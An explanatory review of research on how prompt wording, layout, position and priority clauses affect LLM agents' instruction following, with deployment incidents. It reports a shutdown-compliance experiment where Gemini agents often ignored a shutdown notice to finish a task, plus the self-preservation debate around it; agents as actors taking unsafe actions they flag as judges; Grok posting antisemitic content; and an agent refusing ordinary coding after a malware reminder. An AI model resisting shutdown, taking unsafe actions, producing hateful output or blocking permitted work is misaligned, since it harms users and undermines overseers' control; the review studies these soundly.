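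These scores look worse than they are, because a model failed the whole task if it broke a single applicable instruction. Tasks in the agent half of the test had about 13 such instructions each, so a model that followed each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 45% of those tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also varied the number of conflicts while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and hardest versions, which is better evidence that resolving conflicts was itself difficult. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%.

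Accuracy also depended on whether the lowest or the highest number marked the top priority. Switching from lowest to highest lowered accuracy on the coding tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it by 5.9 for one Qwen model. When the researchers changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, GPT-5.4's overall result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of tasks. Some of that is probably run-to-run noise, since whether the program worked also changed on 3.0% of tasks, and that shouldn't depend on the priority numbers.

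Most of these tests involve small conflicts over format, style or tool choice. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* points out that existing training sets lack conflicts between two whole tasks, and that current models handle such conflicts poorly. For example, a user might ask the purchasing agent to plan a holiday.

### Rewriting an agent's override

A small case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how the order and stated priority of instructions can change together in practice. An agent's instructions began with an emphatic command to read a reference file. In four test cases the agent had no file tools, and it kept trying to read the file until it ran out of time. An automatic optimiser added a sentence lower down telling the agent not to call unavailable tools, which fixed two cases. All four passed after the optimiser moved this exception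 to the top, described it as an override and told the agent not to retry.

The paper attributes much of this to position, but the second edit also changed the rule's priority and content, and four cases can't separate these effects. The agent followed the new exception even though, read literally, it didn't cover the conflict. The exception applied "regardless of any preceding instruction", but the order to read the file now came after it.

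### A stop instruction that conflicts with the task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a much larger test of a priority statement in an agent. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models resisted a shutdown that would interrupt their task. The DeepMind team built a similar environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request a series of maths problems one at a time and submit its answers at the end. At the third request, the agent learned that its next request would shut down its machine. To comply, it had to make that request immediately, leaving the task unfinished. If it did anything else first, the run counted as non-compliance, even if it made the request a moment later.

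With no advance instruction about shutdowns, the agent complied with the shutdown notice in 7% of 1,000 episodes. The user had told it only to finish the task, so this figure is a baseline and doesn't measure disobedience. When the user warned that a shutdown notice might appear and told the agent to allow the shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When the user added that this instruction took precedence over all others, compliance reached 100%. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate in this environment is probably below about 0.3%.

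However, the last change also clarified that the agent had to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that the agent sometimes made no request because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the final 16-point gain came from the precedence clause and how much from this clarification.

With the new message, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes run with each model. Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced resistance without eliminating it. When the DeepMind team tried those prompts in its environment, they again worked less well than the team's own wording. Two priority statements with much the same purpose can therefore differ in effect.

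Unlike its critics, the team argues that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation. Compliance stayed at 100% when the message added that a newer model would replace the agent. It was also 100% under the original instructions when the shutdown came after the task and so didn't conflict with it. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but considers this environment too sensitive to wording to measure one.

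One critic replied that the agent's reasoning was the worrying part. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid a shutdown, because it can't finish its work once it's off. On this view, the precedence clause shows only that the model currently gives explicit instructions more weight than that reasoning. Developers would need a new clause for every other harmful action that served a goal. A defender of the team's interpretation answered that goals and limits that developers can set in plain language are a much easier problem than goals a model carries from one context to another.

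Another critic thought the original warning was clear enough, arguing that a student who has agreed to hand over their pen during a quiz wouldn't try to hide it. The team instead compared the situation to an escape room, where a player might mistake a sudden warning for part of the game. When a model classified the agent's reasoning, this kind of doubt appeared in 33% of non-compliant episodes without the advance instruction and 89% of those with it. This supports the team's explanation of why the agent hesitated, assuming the written reasoning reflects what drove its choice.

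Both sides would expect a clear precedence clause to work in this environment, so the 100% result doesn't show which is right. A more general clause, such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", would be a harder test. The first critic predicted that it wouldn't stop the behaviour. The team's defender agreed, but for a different reason, arguing that the agent can't tell what the user intends in such a strange situation.

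## Experiments on formatting and on position in the context

A developer can also change the layout of the text or its position in the context without changing any instruction or its priority. The best-known effects of layout and position come from experiments on older models answering short questions. In newer experiments, some of them on agents carrying out tasks, layout usually has smaller and less consistent effects. Whether an agent follows a rule seems to depend more on how long the agent has been working than on where the rule appears in its file.

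### Sampling equivalent formats

For their 2023 figures, Sclar and colleagues drew formats at random from their grammar for each of 53 classification tasks. In a format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", the colons or the two bars could change, but not the words. The worked examples in the prompt and their order stayed the same.

Testing hundreds of formats on every question would have cost too much, so they treated the search like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. Their program, FormatSpread, repeats three steps:

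1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, based on the results so far.
2. It draws one value at random from each distribution.
3. It tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch of questions and updates that format's distribution.

The program soon runs most of its tests on formats that do well, but it still tries those it has tested little. It uses half its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats, it found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats for GPT-3.5, and a spread of 56 points on one task.

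A developer who picks a format without testing should usually lose less than the full spread. But the spread remained considerable even with larger models, more examples or instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses). Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so the results don't provide a list of good formats to copy.

### Markdown, prose, JSON and XML in newer models

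In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay, such as a word to avoid or an exact closing sentence. Eliav presented the same rules as Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), unmarked text, prose or a table, and used code to check whether the models followed each rule. In 25 of 30 comparisons between Markdown and unmarked text, the share of rules followed differed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Only a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a sizeable and fairly consistent gap, following up to 4.8 percentage points more of the rules in unmarked text.

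Gemini was an exception. With 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table than when they were in unmarked text, while the other models stayed within about 2.5 points. Many of the affected responses contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules, with no essay. The format apparently made some responses malfunction rather than slightly reducing compliance in all of them.

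Eliav also measured the share of essays that satisfied every rule. It fell from between 59% and 94% with ten rules to under 2% with 80, and Eliav stresses that this happened in every format. However, even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays, so the share with 80 rules is too close to zero to reveal any difference between formats.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a data-leak filter for coding agents, in which a model decides from a written policy what to allow. The filter was 6.1 points more accurate when the policy was in prose than when it was in JSON, a difference too large to be due to chance. With JSON, it blocked fewer harmless requests (1.3% instead of 3.0%), so it must have let through more forbidden ones. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore be due to the filter being less cautious with JSON, like the change in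 caution Gupta and Tanwisuth found between system prompts.

The paper suggests that models learn mostly from prose and may treat JSON as data, which would fit OpenAI's rule that JSON has no authority by default. It also argues that a phrase such as "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical" conveys intent better than a JSON rule. But if the JSON version had no equivalent phrase, the two policies differed in wording as well as format.

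The evidence on XML, which marks the start and end of each part with named tags, is about task success rather than compliance. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave coding agents 100 software-repair tasks and varied the format of their input. Markdown combined with XML tags did best, with success rates of 33% for one model and 42% for another, compared with 27% and 38% for pure XML. The paper concludes that the two formats complement each other, but chance could easily produce differences of six and four tasks out of 100.

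### Tool descriptions

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called an available tool in tasks about graphs and molecules. Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of the graph tasks, depending on which of three wordings the tool's description used. Qwen3-8B's rate varied less, at 81%, 96% and 92%.

Moving the description into the system prompt changed each model's highest call rate by 24 to 51 points. It made Qwen3-8B call the tool in every molecule task, regardless of the wording of the rest of the prompt. But in Llama-3.1-8B, it widened the spread across wordings from 22 to 52 points.

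In the same experiment, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B called the tool on graph tasks varied by 99 percentage points across wordings of the prompt. The researchers traced this spread to clauses in some wordings that specified an output format. When they removed those clauses and ended every wording with the same sentence, the spread fell to zero. The clauses may have led the model to answer immediately instead of calling the tool first. In Llama the spread fell from 69 to 9 points, but in Phi-4 it barely changed, and in Qwen3-8B it rose from 10 to 21.

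*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed tool schemas, the structured definitions that give a tool's name and inputs, while keeping the actions the same. Success varied substantially between equivalent schemas, even for the best models. A schema that made one model fail tended to make others fail too, unlike the formats in Sclar and colleagues' experiments. Training restored performance on a schema only if that version appeared in the training data. With reinforcement learning, the gains extended to new combinations of changes the model had trained on, but not to new kinds of change. The ALFWorld agents similarly struggled with synonyms that their training hadn't covered.

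### The same fact in a verdict and in an action

The form of the request can also change how much a safety fact affects an agent's response. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested percentages of risk aversion, wrote 300 pairs of agent situations that differed in a single fact. In one pair, an agent is about to upload a file, and the policy permits the transfer in one version and prohibits it in the other. The task, the earlier observations and the proposed action stay the same.

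The researchers presented each situation in three ways. In the first, the model gave a verdict on whether to allow the action. In the second, it acted as the agent but could only take that action or stop. In the third, it chose its next action freely. The fact that determined whether the action was safe appeared in the same form each time, so only the way the model had to respond varied. Sensitivity is how much more often the model blocked the action when the fact made it unsafe, in percentage points. A model that blocks every unsafe action and no safe one scores 100, while a model that ignores the fact scores zero.

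| Model | Verdict | Take the action or stop | Free choice of next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM is the clearest example. As a judge, it blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions and 0.6% of safe ones, but as an agent with a free choice, it took 98.3% of the unsafe actions. The purchasing agent may still place a $600 order even if its developer has asked the model whether the order breaks the rules and got the right answer.

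Some pairs may be less clear than intended. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, and both approved only 105 of them on every criterion. Unclear pairs would lower sensitivity under all three kinds of request, so they don't easily explain the differences in sensitivity between the three.

Chen and colleagues then tested two features of the request separately. Telling the model that it was only making a decision, with no follow-up, raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. This instruction combined several cues, so the gain can't be attributed to any one phrase. Restricting the model to taking the action or stopping had mixed effects, raising DeepSeek's average sensitivity by 20.4 points but lowering Gemma's by 6.3. Models chose an alternative action in only 111 of 43,200 responses, so just having other options changed their decisions about the original action.

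### A reasoning instruction inside a long prompt

An instruction that works alone can fail when a developer adds others around it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found a case in InterviewMate, a coaching program for job interviews. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get the car washed. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo instructed the model to work through the situation, task, action and result in that order.

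Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with a ten-line prompt. Jo then tested the same four steps inside InterviewMate's actual prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which can make the model state a conclusion before it has reasoned. In one manual test, the response first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. But this transcript doesn't represent the runs that failed most, since none of the 20 responses with the first profile noticed this requirement. The model may have reasoned badly because it had already chosen an answer, or it may have skipped the reasoning to meet the prompt's target of 30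 to 60 words.

Jo also ran the tests with the model's separate thinking stage off, and a model that can reason privately before it writes might do better with the same prompt. The comparison covers one question and changes the prompt's length, role and conflicting instructions together, so it can't show that length alone caused the failure. Still, it gives developers a reason to test an instruction inside the full prompt that the agent will use.

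### Why a standing rule differs from a fact

The classic result on position is known as "lost in the middle". *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) traces it to experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which models answered questions about several documents. The models did best when the relevant information was at the start or end of the context and worse when it was in the middle, so plotting performance against position gives a U-shaped curve.

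Retrieving a fact and following a rule make different demands on a model. When a user asks for the name of a star, the question comes near the end of the context and often shares words with the passage that answers it, which gives the model a cue for what to look for. No question prompts an agent to follow a standing rule, so it has to recognise at every step that the rule applies. It also has to apply the rule repeatedly, often against its usual habits, while a retrieval test needs one answer. McMillan tentatively suggests that the missing cue may explain why the effect of position on retrieving facts need not carry over to following rules.

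Current models have also become good at retrieving facts from fairly long texts. In a second experiment with invented facts, all five models Eliav tested recalled 98% to 100% of the facts from texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, in every format. At a nominal 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 82% to 87% in three formats, but only 38% in unmarked text.

Moving a block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message can change compliance even without a competing instruction. With 160 rules, Eliav found that the move raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for the larger Qwen model, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The prompts contained only the rules and a short task, so the move hardly changed the rules' distance from the response. The models' training on message roles is therefore a more likely cause than the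 architectural bias towards certain positions.

### Position within a configuration file

McMillan ran the most direct test of whether a rule's position affects an agent. Claude Code worked on five tasks in a web application, with an instruction in its configuration file, CLAUDE.md, to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. The stated reason was that an internal audit system needed the comment. A program checked whether each function started with it. Without a configuration file, the agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so its appearance in runs with the file could be attributed to the instruction.

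The full study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most sessions and two Opus models for the rest. McMillan varied four features of the configuration, with 50 sessions for each combination tested. The main results for Sonnet are shares of functions with the comment:

| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file, in lines | 25, 100, 250, 500 | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
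| Line of the rule in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | 1, 2, 4 | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the three combinations of features that McMillan tested. But failing to detect an effect isn't the same as showing that there is none. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors for length and for the contradicting rule:

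Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

The factor was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradiction, so the data were about 10 and 19 times more probable without an effect than with one. These ratios depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand, but under every assumption McMillan tried, the data were at least 4.5 times more probable without an effect. The length result concerns a steady trend from shorter to longer files, so it provides less evidence against the possibility that a medium length works best.

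Position and the number of files have no such positive support. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on the second. McMillan concludes that the study rules out position effects above about 6 points but not smaller ones. Even ruling out the larger effects may be too confident, because the margin of error on this gap was also about 5.9 points, so the interval runs from roughly zero to nearly 12. The margin is probably too narrow as well, because it treats functions from the same session as independent.

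The experiment found no U-shape, but it was a weak test for one. A 250-line file contains only two or three thousand tokens, and Claude Code places it near the start of the context. If a session grows to 50,000 tokens, moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom shifts it by about 5% of the context's length. The architectural account predicts little change from such a small move, so the result doesn't count against it. The result does mean that developers are unlikely to get agents to follow an often-ignored rule by rearranging a file of this size.

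The result for contradictions should also be interpreted with care, because conflicts strongly affected models in other experiments. The second file told the agent not to put ordinary comments inside functions, while the main file required one particular comment and gave a reason for it. An agent could reasonably treat the required comment as an exception to a general style rule. A second file that banned `// @tracked` by name might have had more effect.

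### Tasks and the length of a session

The agent's task affected compliance much more than the layout of its instructions did. Compliance ranged from 84.4% when the agent built a button to 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It differed by 26.2 percentage points between the sidebar and a new analytics page, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, and one task is not enough to conclude that editing is generally harder than writing.

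Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each additional function, the odds of compliance (the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying) were about 5.6% lower on average. At that rate, compliance would fall from 75% to about 63% after ten more functions.

McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test it. The trend is far too strong to be a chance result, and it went in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger program. Its cause is still unclear. Among the three longer tasks, the odds fell by 4.5% per function in the sidebar task and by 17% in the analytics task, but did not decline overall in the task of adding user accounts.

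The kind of code also changed during a session. In the analytics task, compliance in files for page components, such as charts, fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% in functions 16 to 23, but it stayed high throughout in files for whole pages and layouts. The agent may therefore have been losing track of the rule, or it may have judged that the rule mattered less for some kinds of function. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still complied in 55% of the functions after that, so most agents did not simply forget the rule at some point.

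Absolute compliance rates don't transfer well between settings. With the same instructions, compliance was 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 54.9% for Opus 4.6, and 56.7% for Sonnet in the larger program. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a different version of Claude Code with a thinking mode on, so the gain may not come from the model itself.

The rule was also deliberately trivial, so an agent could hardly misunderstand it and code could score it exactly. Most useful instructions are less clear-cut. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that guided people through written reflection. When its prompt said to avoid long responses, the agent wrote 3.8 sentences per turn. In a second study, with an explicit limit of two sentences, it wrote 2.3. It asked gently challenging questions only 1.2% of the time, although its prompt told it to ask them. McMillan's findings may therefore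 apply better to precise rules, such as the purchasing agent's $500 limit, than to vague ones, such as "avoid risk". McMillan also used a single phrasing of the rule, so the study doesn't measure how much the results depend on its wording.

### Rules that fade during a long run

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured compliance at set points in a longer conversation. Agents based on 12 models investigated a simulated server fault. On the second turn, they read a file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five forbidding something. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and code checked the report against the rules. These are some of the results, with 30 runs for each figure:

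| Turn | Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | Mistral Large 3: include incident number | Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | Qwen 3.5: end with a set marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% | 37% | 23% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 100% | 27% | 40% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 100% | 10% | 33% |

Gamage concludes that models become less likely to follow prohibitions but keep following requirements. Compliance with the rule against bullet points clearly declined in these two models, but the data don't fully support the general claim. Mistral followed its bans on first-person pronouns and the word "however" at least 90% of the time at every stage. From the start, Qwen left the required closing marker out of more than half of its reports. Compliance may decline mainly when a rule goes against a strong habit, such as using bullet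 points in a long incident report.

The model's own earlier messages may also contribute. Each time a model includes the incident number, it adds another example to the context for it to copy. Similarly, if it uses bullet points once, it can copy them in later messages. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this imitation from a weakening of the original rule's influence.

In another condition, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools. At turn 5, this lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. With two other models, Gamage also tried tool descriptions of similar length but unrelated to cloud operations. These accounted for 38% of the extra violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. The subject of the added text therefore mattered more than its length, which an account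 based only on position can't explain.

Across all runs, however, violations rose with the number of tokens but not with the number of turns. The runs with extra tools also had many more tokens, especially early on, so this pattern doesn't show that length alone caused the increase.

The conversations reached about 35,000 tokens at most, well within the range where the models in Eliav's experiment recalled facts almost perfectly. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that an agent may break a rule it could still quote if asked.

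Compliance did not fade in every model. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in any run without the extra tools. Claude Sonnet 4 broke at least one rule in 16% of runs at turn 5 and 27% at turn 25, a modest change given how few runs there were. GPT-4o broke at least one in every run at turn 5, so this measure could not show a later decline. All eight rules concerned formatting and came from a file the agent read, not from its system prompt, so compliance may have faded faster than it would with a developer's standing instructions.

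### Reminders

A reminder might supply the missing cue when an agent can still find a rule but doesn't apply it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting instructions together with other tasks, and the other tasks lowered compliance with the formatting. Adding one sentence at the end, "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above", raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. The sentence didn't repeat any of the rules, so the models must still have had access to them. But it stressed the word "all", so the gain may come partly from emphasis and not only from the reminder's late position.

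*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar method for longer sessions. Its coding agent, OpenDev, tended to neglect instructions such as running tests after each change as the conversation grew. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would have taken up a lot of space in the context, so the developers made the software insert a short reminder just before the step where the agent usually went wrong. They report that the agent followed the reminder noticeably better when it came as a user message than as a system message. This is their experience with one agent, and in Eliav's experiment, which of these roles worked better varied by model.

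Reminders on a fixed schedule may come too late. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, based on when compliance with the ban on bullet points fell to about 50%. With the extra tools present, Qwen's compliance was down to 10% by turn 5, before the first reminder would have arrived.

For the purchasing agent, the natural place for a reminder is just before it submits an order. Ordinary code can enforce the $500 limit, so a reminder would be more useful for the instruction to "avoid risk", which no simple check can enforce. However, the measured gains from reminders were for formatting rules.

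## Records from deployed agents

Companies that run agents for the public sometimes explain what went wrong after they changed a prompt. These accounts can show that a change mattered to real users, which experiments on small test tasks can't. The accounts are weaker evidence about which words caused the problem, because companies often change the prompt, the model and the surrounding software within a few weeks and rarely publish the tests behind their explanations.

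### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Because the model tended to write long answers, Anthropic also added a line to Claude Code's system prompt at release, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

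While investigating complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew a length limit in the prompt four days after releasing it.

Removing one line and measuring again is about as close as a deployment record comes to an experiment. A team that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a 3% drop by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be chance. The test doesn't show whether the 25-word limit or the 100-word limit caused the drop. Anthropic also writes that the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might be harmless in a different prompt. The word limit in Jo's interview coach may have caused a similar problem.

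Complaints alone couldn't have identified the line, because two other faults had affected users in the preceding weeks. Anthropic had set the default amount of reasoning lower from 4 March to 7 April, and from 26 March to 10 April a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It is also uncertain when the line was removed. InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. If that is right, complaints from before and after the announcement may have come from users of the same prompt.

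### Instructions that agents applied too broadly

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the team's explanation that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

Willison (2025) reproduces another part of the explanation, in which the team describes testing the instructions in parts and tracing the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The third read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

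According to the team, that last line made Grok prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly. Most people would take the line as advice on style. An employee told to match a customer's tone wouldn't repeat the customer's slurs, because they would assume that the firm's other rules still applied. The case fits the underspecification account if nothing in the prompt ranked Grok's other rules above matching the tone.

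The evidence for these three lines is weaker than in the Claude Code case, because the quoted explanation gives no rates of bad responses with and without each line. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also updated Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction overlaps with one of the old lines. If the new instruction and the old lines were both in force, removing the old lines could show that the behaviour depended on them, but not that they would have caused it alone. In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI linked an apparent shift to the right in Grok's answers to a prompt change that Monday, 7 July, but the two changes were too close together for the timing to show which was responsible.

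A user of Anthropic's agents describes a simpler case of an agent misreading an instruction's scope in *Regression*, a Hacker News thread about a bug report. Each time the agent read a file, the software added an instruction to check it for malware. The agent would find that the file was harmless, decide that it still wasn't allowed to write or improve any code, and stop. This is one person's account and gives no failure rate, but it suggests that a reminder placed just before the agent acts, which helped in the experiments on formatting, can also stop legitimate work if the agent misunderstands what the reminder applies to.

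### Fixed values and code words

*Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent that called a search tool. Microsoft engineers wanted to compare search settings, so the agent had to send exactly the values they chose. The prompt said that the agent "MUST" use a given format, in which `top`, the number of results to return, was 9. GPT-4o-mini sent that value in 68.4% of 1,135 calls.

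The engineers then replaced `top` with a field called `code` and the number with the word "dinosaur". The server translated this word into nine results and the other settings for that experiment. The agent sent the right code in all 1,135 calls, and the engineers report the same result in dozens of later experiments.

Microsoft attributes this to models having learned what a parameter like `top` does and adjusting it to suit the search, whereas "dinosaur" gives them no reason to change anything. This fits the learned-association account, but the prompt was also ambiguous. The query in its required format was a placeholder for the agent to fill in, so a careful reader might have taken the 9 as a sample value too. A prompt with the instruction "always set `top` to 9, whatever the query" would help to separate the two explanations. So would a code word with some meaning, such as "top-k=9", which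 the engineers didn't test. The engineers saw the same kind of problem in models up to GPT-5-mini, but give a rate only for GPT-4o-mini.

The failures would have spoiled the experiment whatever their cause. If nearly a third of calls don't use the assigned setting, each group being compared contains a mix of settings. In a finished product, the engineers would keep such settings on the server, where the agent can't change them.

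### What developers advise

A capitalised "MUST" did not produce the number 9, and model developers now advise using such emphasis more sparingly. These companies know how they trained their models and can test them extensively, but their prompting guides contain few measurements, so the guides are best read as expert opinion. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that advice about one model needs retesting before anyone applies it to another.

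Much of the advice has changed as models have improved:

| Subject | For earlier models | For later models |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on using tools (Anthropic) | "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | "Use this tool when...", for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Checking its own work (Anthropic) | Ask the model to verify its answer | Remove such requests for Opus 5 |
| Repetition (Anthropic) | Explain a tool in the system prompt and again in its description | Explain it only in the description |
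| Absolute words (OpenAI) | Use "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" to control behaviour | Keep them for rules without exceptions, for GPT-5.5 |
| Procedure (OpenAI) | Prescribe the steps | Describe the outcome and let GPT-5.5 choose the steps |

Anthropic explains that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so wording that made older models use a tool often enough can make these use it too often. Emphasis may work like the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, making a model readier to use a tool but no better at judging when to use it. To help models decide when to use a tool, OpenAI recommends decision rules in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, such as searching again only if a required fact is missing. Both companies still use some emphasis in their sample prompts. Anthropic writes in one that the model "MUST read the file" before answering, and OpenAI writes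 in another that it "must always" begin with an update for the user.

Anthropic also recommends giving reasons. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic gave the same general advice for its Claude 4 models in 2025 and has kept it. But a reason also adds information, so a model told about the speech engine might avoid tables and emoji too. Any improvement could therefore come from the fuller specification rather than the gentler tone.

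The companies' advice on placement can conflict. Anthropic tells developers to put long documents near the top of a prompt, above the instructions and the question, and reports that this improves performance in all its models. OpenAI recommends putting the parts that stay the same first and the parts that change last, so that its servers can reuse work on text they have already processed, which is called caching. Its advice therefore concerns cost and speed, not compliance. If an agent receives the same instructions with a new contract each time, Anthropic's order puts the contract first and OpenAI's puts it last.

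The position of an instruction may matter less than it used to. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its earlier models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start, which was one reason it repeated them. With newer models, it could delete the repeats. McMillan's results for configuration files are consistent with this but only weakly support it.

In the same article, Anthropic says it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. This suggests most of the text was unnecessary for the tasks in those evaluations. The result doesn't show that the agent's other behaviour stayed the same, and three months earlier the company's usual evaluations had failed to detect the harm from the length limit.

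Models that follow instructions better may need them written more carefully, at least where rules conflict. The technology site KOCPC reports that OpenAI advises developers using GPT-6 Astra to state which of their rule files takes priority. Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors, which also makes it more sensitive to contradictions. If one file has an instruction to ask when data is missing and another has an instruction not to stop for questions, Astra may stop work altogether.

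### Configuration files in public projects

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) cite a count of more than 60,000 public projects with configuration files for agents. They studied 12 of these projects in detail. The files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Eight contained an overview of the code, and four of those described its directories one by one.

To test whether the files help, the researchers gave four coding agents 138 tasks from these projects, with the team's own file, a model-generated file, or no file. Compared with no file, the teams' files raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while the generated ones lowered it slightly. In the revised version of the paper, the researchers describe both differences as statistically insignificant, so their original conclusion that such files tend to reduce success now has little support. The files more clearly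 raised costs, by about 23% for generated files and up to 19% for the teams' own.

The agents mostly did what the files asked. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Projects that mention uv may be the ones that need it, which could explain some of the gap, but agents also used such tools more when the researchers added a file to the same tasks. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the overviews didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. An agent can therefore follow its instructions without becoming more likely to complete its task, so a developer who measures only task success won't learn whether it followed them.

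Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. The agents received no context file, the full file in the prompt, or reference pages they could consult when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs, respectively, and Codex in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, so these results can't rule out a useful benefit or a real harm.

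Khatri inspected the failed runs. In those that narrowly failed, the agents had usually made a programming mistake or chosen the wrong design, and nothing in the project's file would have prevented it.

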